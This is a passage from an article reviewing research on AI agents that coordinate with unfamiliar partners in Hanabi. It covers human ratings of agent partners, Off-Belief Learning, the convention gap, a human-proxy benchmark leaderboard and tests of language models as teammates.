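It is less clear whether the study reproduced the preference for SmartBot over Other-Play. In one place the paper calls their teamwork ratings "comparable" and says this supports the 2021 finding, although that finding was a strong preference for SmartBot. Elsewhere it says the Other-Play and Any-Play agents had markedly lower ratings than the others. If the ratings were close, the choice of participants might be part of the reason. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and in 2021 mainly the experts disliked Other-Play.

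The Other-Play and Any-Play agents scored highest on average when paired with agents built by other methods, at 16.4 and 16.1 points. The three Off-Belief Learning agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8 on the same test. With people, the Off-Belief Learning agents had higher scores and higher ratings than the Other-Play and Any-Play agents. An agent can therefore do well with a varied group of other agents and still be a worse partner for people, although its score with them depends on which agents are in the group.

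### Can anything predict which partner people will like?

The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The second column excludes RandomBot, which is so unlike the other agents that it can create or hide a correlation by itself.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
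| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with agents from the same method | not tested | 0.23 |
| Cross-play with agents from other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely each move depends on the previous one (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card it should know is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
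| Playing a card it should know is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

People tended to prefer partners with whom they scored higher, but the relationship was weak. With RandomBot excluded, score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings (the correlation of 0.20, squared). Siu and colleagues point out that several measures that involved no human players predicted the ratings at least as well as the score people achieved.

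That comparison needs some caution, partly because the score with people varied from person to person, while every other measure had just one value per agent. Without RandomBot, the correlations for those other measures rest on only seven agents, three of them trained with Off-Belief Learning. Almost anything that sets those three apart will correlate with high ratings, whether or not players care about it. The strongest correlation also came from fitting a curve that peaks in the middle, which can fit seven agents more easily than a straight line can.

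Siu and colleagues also argue that agents should avoid moves that look irrational. They estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards cards it should know are playable would lower its teamwork rating by nine points. But apart from RandomBot, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate goes well beyond the data. SmartBot also made this mistake more often than Other-Play in games between agents (0.4% against 0.1%), so the mistake can't explain why the players in 2021 preferred SmartBot.

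The study has more direct evidence from a button that players could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. The agent should have known that the card was unplayable in 43% of the plays they flagged, and that it was playable in only 13% of the discards they flagged. Obvious blunders like these bothered people, but made up less than half of the moves they objected to.

### Comparing agents with a human partner

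In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had people rate human partners in the same way as AI partners, which neither of these studies did. They were testing two new questionnaires. In one, people rate how cooperative a partner seemed, for example whether it made its goals clear. In the other, they rate whether the two players felt like a team and how much each contributed.

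In the Hanabi part of the study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners. One was another person, and one was Piers, a rule-based agent whose rules came from human play. The third was a Rainbow agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Rating | Person | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
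| Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Teaming: sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Piers's ratings were surprisingly close to those of human partners. Humans scored slightly higher for cooperativity, but the difference in overall teaming was not significant. Rainbow scored much lower than either on both questionnaires. Its overall teaming score would have been lower still without players' ratings of their own contributions, which were about the same whoever they played with.

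Players learned after the games, but before filling in the questionnaires, whether their partner was a person or an artificial agent. This could have affected how they rated people compared with agents. It matters less for comparing Piers with Rainbow, since players knew both were artificial.

The large gap between those two does not show that rule-based agents make better partners in general. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, had found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners played well only with partners they had met in training, although training with one of the partners led to a much more general policy. Attig and colleagues therefore expected their Rainbow agent to do badly with people. A weak learned agent suited their purpose, because they needed partners of clearly different quality to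 check that the questionnaire ratings would differ between them. They left linking the ratings to performance measures, such as scores and errors, to later work, so the low ratings may partly reflect games that went badly.

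## Do newer agents coordinate better with unfamiliar partners?

Other-Play removed codes based on particular colours but left other private conventions in place, such as "any colour hint means play card 5". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), published a year later, presents a method that starts with no conventions and then adds them in a fixed order. Agents from separate runs of this method played together almost as well as copies of one agent do, and they also did better with an agent that imitates human play.

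### How Off-Belief Learning works

A Hanabi agent has to guess why its partner made its past moves and what the partner will do next. In self-play, the agent bases both guesses on the policy the agents are currently learning, so the two players can gradually develop a code of their own. In Off-Belief Learning, the agent interprets past moves as if the players had followed a fixed base policy, $\pi_0$, but plans as if both will follow the new policy, $\pi_1$, from now on.

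The simplest base policy picks moves at random. If a random player hints that card 4 is green, the agent learns that the card is green, and nothing about why the partner chose that hint. In symbols, a player who has seen $h$ values the position at

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each such history if both players have played $\pi_0$ so far, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the number of points the team can expect to score from there if both switch to $\pi_1$.

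Training in Hanabi works like this:

1. The base policy plays many games, and a neural network learns from them to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen.
2. The learning agent chooses a move in a real game. The network draws a possible hand for the agent, and the program copies the game with that hand in place of the real one.
3. The program makes the agent's move in the copy and lets the partner reply. The agent learns from the points in the copy.

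The swapped hand stops private codes from forming. Suppose the partner has started to hint green only when card 4 is playable. In the copy, card 4 is green but could have any rank, because a random player might have given the hint whether or not the card was playable. Playing it often loses a life, so the agent never learns to act on the code, and the partner gains nothing by using it.

The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to play competently from now on. An agent trained to play well with a random partner doesn't learn to do this. In the cat-and-dog game from the first section, that agent ends the game immediately for one point, because a random Bob would waste anything Alice showed him. The Off-Belief Learning agents removed the wall and earned 5 points, whether they played with copies of themselves or with agents from other training runs.

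Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given base policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the base policy fixes what the agent believes and therefore how much each option is worth. Those values settle the last move, since the theory gives equally good options equal probability. The last move then settles the values one move earlier, and so on. In self-play, the beliefs aren't fixed in this way, because they depend on the policy that the agents are still learning.

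### Adding conventions one level at a time

The policy learned from a random base is level 1, and each later level repeats the procedure with the previous level as its base. A level 1 player tends to share useful facts, so a level 2 player can infer that a card is more likely to matter if its partner gives a hint about it. Separate training runs start each level from nearly the same beliefs, so they should add nearly the same conventions.

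The table shows average two-player scores, counting a game as zero if the team runs out of lives. The human clone is an agent trained only to imitate games from Board Game Arena. The rank-hinting partner is an Other-Play agent that uses rank hints to get cards played, and the colour-hinting partner is a similar agent that a bonus early in training pushed towards colour hints.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hinting partner | With colour-hinting partner | With human clone |
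|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

When agents play with copies of themselves, level 1 scores almost 21 points by taking hints literally, so conventions add only about three points. It has already identified the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards it plays. Most of the improvement with the human clone also comes at the early levels, and levels 3 and 4 together add less than a point.

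The higher levels don't score better with every partner. From level 2 to level 4, the score rises by three points with the colour-hinting partner but falls by one and a half with the rank-hinting one. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) offer a likely reason in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. They studied the released agents, including an unpublished level 5, and found that the levels mostly learn one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. At level 5, 40% of all plays are of cards that the partner has just hinted by colour. Based on the literal information alone, 41% of those plays should fail, but only 0.8% do.

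That comparison is an example of the "convention gap", which *The Convention Gap* defines as the failure rate that literal information predicts minus the actual failure rate. The gap rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, compared with 26.2 for pairs of people. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces one. But the method is supposed to produce this rise from level to level.

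People sometimes respond to a hint about one card by playing another, which the agents hardly ever do. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays, related to the finesse, in which a person was told the colour of one card and immediately played a different card that no hint had touched. Based only on the literal information in the hints, these plays had an almost 70% risk of failing, but fewer than 6% failed. Level 5 rarely makes such plays, even though it averages 24.2 points, compared with 18.5 in that sample of human games, so an agent can be the stronger player and still not understand its partner's hints.

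### Does the training code matter?

The cross-play scores above come from separate runs of the same code. Two developers would each write their own code, and small programming choices can change what an agent learns. For their Yokai experiment, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They dropped 11 versions whose agents were weak even in self-play. Other-Play agents from the remaining versions scored almost the same whether or not their partners came from the same version.

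For the remaining versions, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 4.75 to 4.94 points for pairs from different versions and 4.61 to 5.17 for pairs from the same version. However, one team wrote all 22 versions, so they probably varied less than versions written by developers who had only a written description to work from. The experiment also did not include Off-Belief Learning.

### Stand-ins for human partners

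Testing every new agent with people is slow and hard to repeat. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, replaces the people with human proxies, agents trained on records of human games. The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and trained two proxies for each team size.

Each proxy first learned to predict the move that a person made in a given position. Pure imitation is brittle, because one odd move can lead to positions that the records don't cover. Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player imitators bombed out in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player ones in 76% and 66%. The researchers therefore continued with reinforcement learning in self-play, while penalising each proxy for moving away from its imitation policy. Training minimised

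$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{imitation}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies' move probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Afterwards, no proxy bombed out in more than 0.34% of games with copies. The two-player proxies' top choice still matched the human move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than before.

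Entrants can train on 3,079 released games, 1,858 of them for two players, but the proxies stay on the organisers' server. An entrant registers the experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves. The table shows the initial leaderboard, which again counts a bombed-out game as zero.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
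|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Best response to imitated play | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
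| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *For comparison: the proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Best response to imitated play first trains an imitator on the released games, then trains a second agent to score well with it. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with many partners, here 36 self-play agents saved at four stages of their training. DeepSeek-R1 is a general-purpose language model that was not trained for Hanabi. It played only 100 games, so its lead over the next agent in the three-player version may be due to chance.

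Off-Belief Learning won the two-player test without human games and came within two points of the proxies' own score. The methods that learned from the released games did worse, though more data would have helped them. A best response built on the full collection averaged 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three. Other-Play's median was five points above its mean, which suggests it usually worked well with the proxies but sometimes failed completely.

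Level 4 scored 21.04 with the proxies here and 16.76 with the human clone in 2021, but the partners were different, so the higher score isn't evidence that the agent improved. The 2021 clone was trained only to imitate humans, whereas reinforcement learning had made the proxies much more robust.

### What the proxies leave out

The proxies come from one online community, whose players follow the H-Group conventions. Those conventions allow variety, but casual players elsewhere may use none of them. The proxies are also steadier than real players on the same site. The two-player proxies average about 23 points with copies of themselves, compared with 18.5 in the human sample that *The Convention Gap* drew from hanab.live.

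Imitation may also lose the most distinctively human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released games. It kept the rule that a colour hint means "play this card", but when a hint pointed to a different card, it did no better than expected from the literal information alone. The official proxies, which the study did not test, learned from about 60 times as many games and may have kept more of these conventions.

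Researchers can ask people, but not proxies, whether they distrust a partner or have given up on it, and people's ratings of an agent can differ sharply from the score they reach with it. Dizdarević and colleagues checked their proxies against game records, for example by comparing how often the proxies and the recorded players gave hints. They describe games between proxies and people as the ultimate validation, but left them to future work.

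### Language models as players

Language models learn from human writing, including writing about Hanabi, so they might start out with some of the conventions that people use. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games per team size. The best models, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Models that don't reason at length before answering mostly scored below 10. Teams kept their points after running out of lives, so the scoring was more generous than in the challenge.

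The best results also depended on the game software, which listed every colour and rank that each card could still have. When the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower.

Nearly all of these teams were copies of one model. For the mixed teams, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent with one to four o4-mini agents, and each agent kept its own notes. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In the five-player game, replacing one o4-mini agent with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. By contrast, a single outsider had ruined most games among the learned agents of 2019.

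This is encouraging, but the researchers call it preliminary evidence, and they tested only one pair of models. The scoring also reduces the effect of misread hints. DeepSeek-R1 faced a harder test with the human proxies, whose conventions it hadn't learned by playing. In the two-player version, it ran out of lives in at least half of its games, even though its instructions described those conventions.

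In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that different language models also coordinated poorly when paired in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. The models scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that a reinforcement learning method reaches. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. In a typical case, the receiver took a hint to mean that the card would eventually be playable, but the giver had not meant that.

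The newest models in that study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, played only the cat-and-dog game. A more capable model wasn't necessarily a better partner for a stranger. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall, the best first move for strangers, at most 11% of the time, while the older GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time. Claude Opus 5 went from never removing it to removing it 74% of the time when allowed to reason for longer.

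Giving both models a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed their coordination in the cat-and-dog game for every pair the researchers tried, but it did not raise scores in the small version of Hanabi.

### Learning a partner's conventions

The agents described so far all try to play in a way that suits a stranger from the first move. In 2019, Bard and colleagues proposed a different test, in which an agent watches ten of its partners' games before joining them. None of the studies in this section ran that test. The closest is the 2025 challenge, where entrants learn from thousands of released games before they play with the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues cite earlier work by Nekoei and colleagues, which found that zero-shot coordination methods struggle to adapt to new partners.

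Off-Belief Learning agents interpret every past move as if a fixed base policy had chosen it, so they can't learn a partner's habits, such as always hinting the card to the right of the one the partner wants played. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people can adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a game, and that their method doesn't capture this.

Some evidence suggests that language models can adapt to a partner in a simpler setting. Hayler and colleagues had them play ten rounds of a game like cat-and-dog, so a pair could work out a code in the early rounds and use it later. Taking the safe option every time earns 50 points. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 83, so they were clearly settling on codes as they played.

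Both players in each pair were the same model, though. The researchers also asked five models to write programs for the game in advance. These averaged 96 points when one program played both roles, but only about 25 when programs by different models were paired, half the 50 they would have earned by playing safe. When told to avoid arbitrary conventions, the language models that played move by move stopped forming codes and played safe, earning 50.
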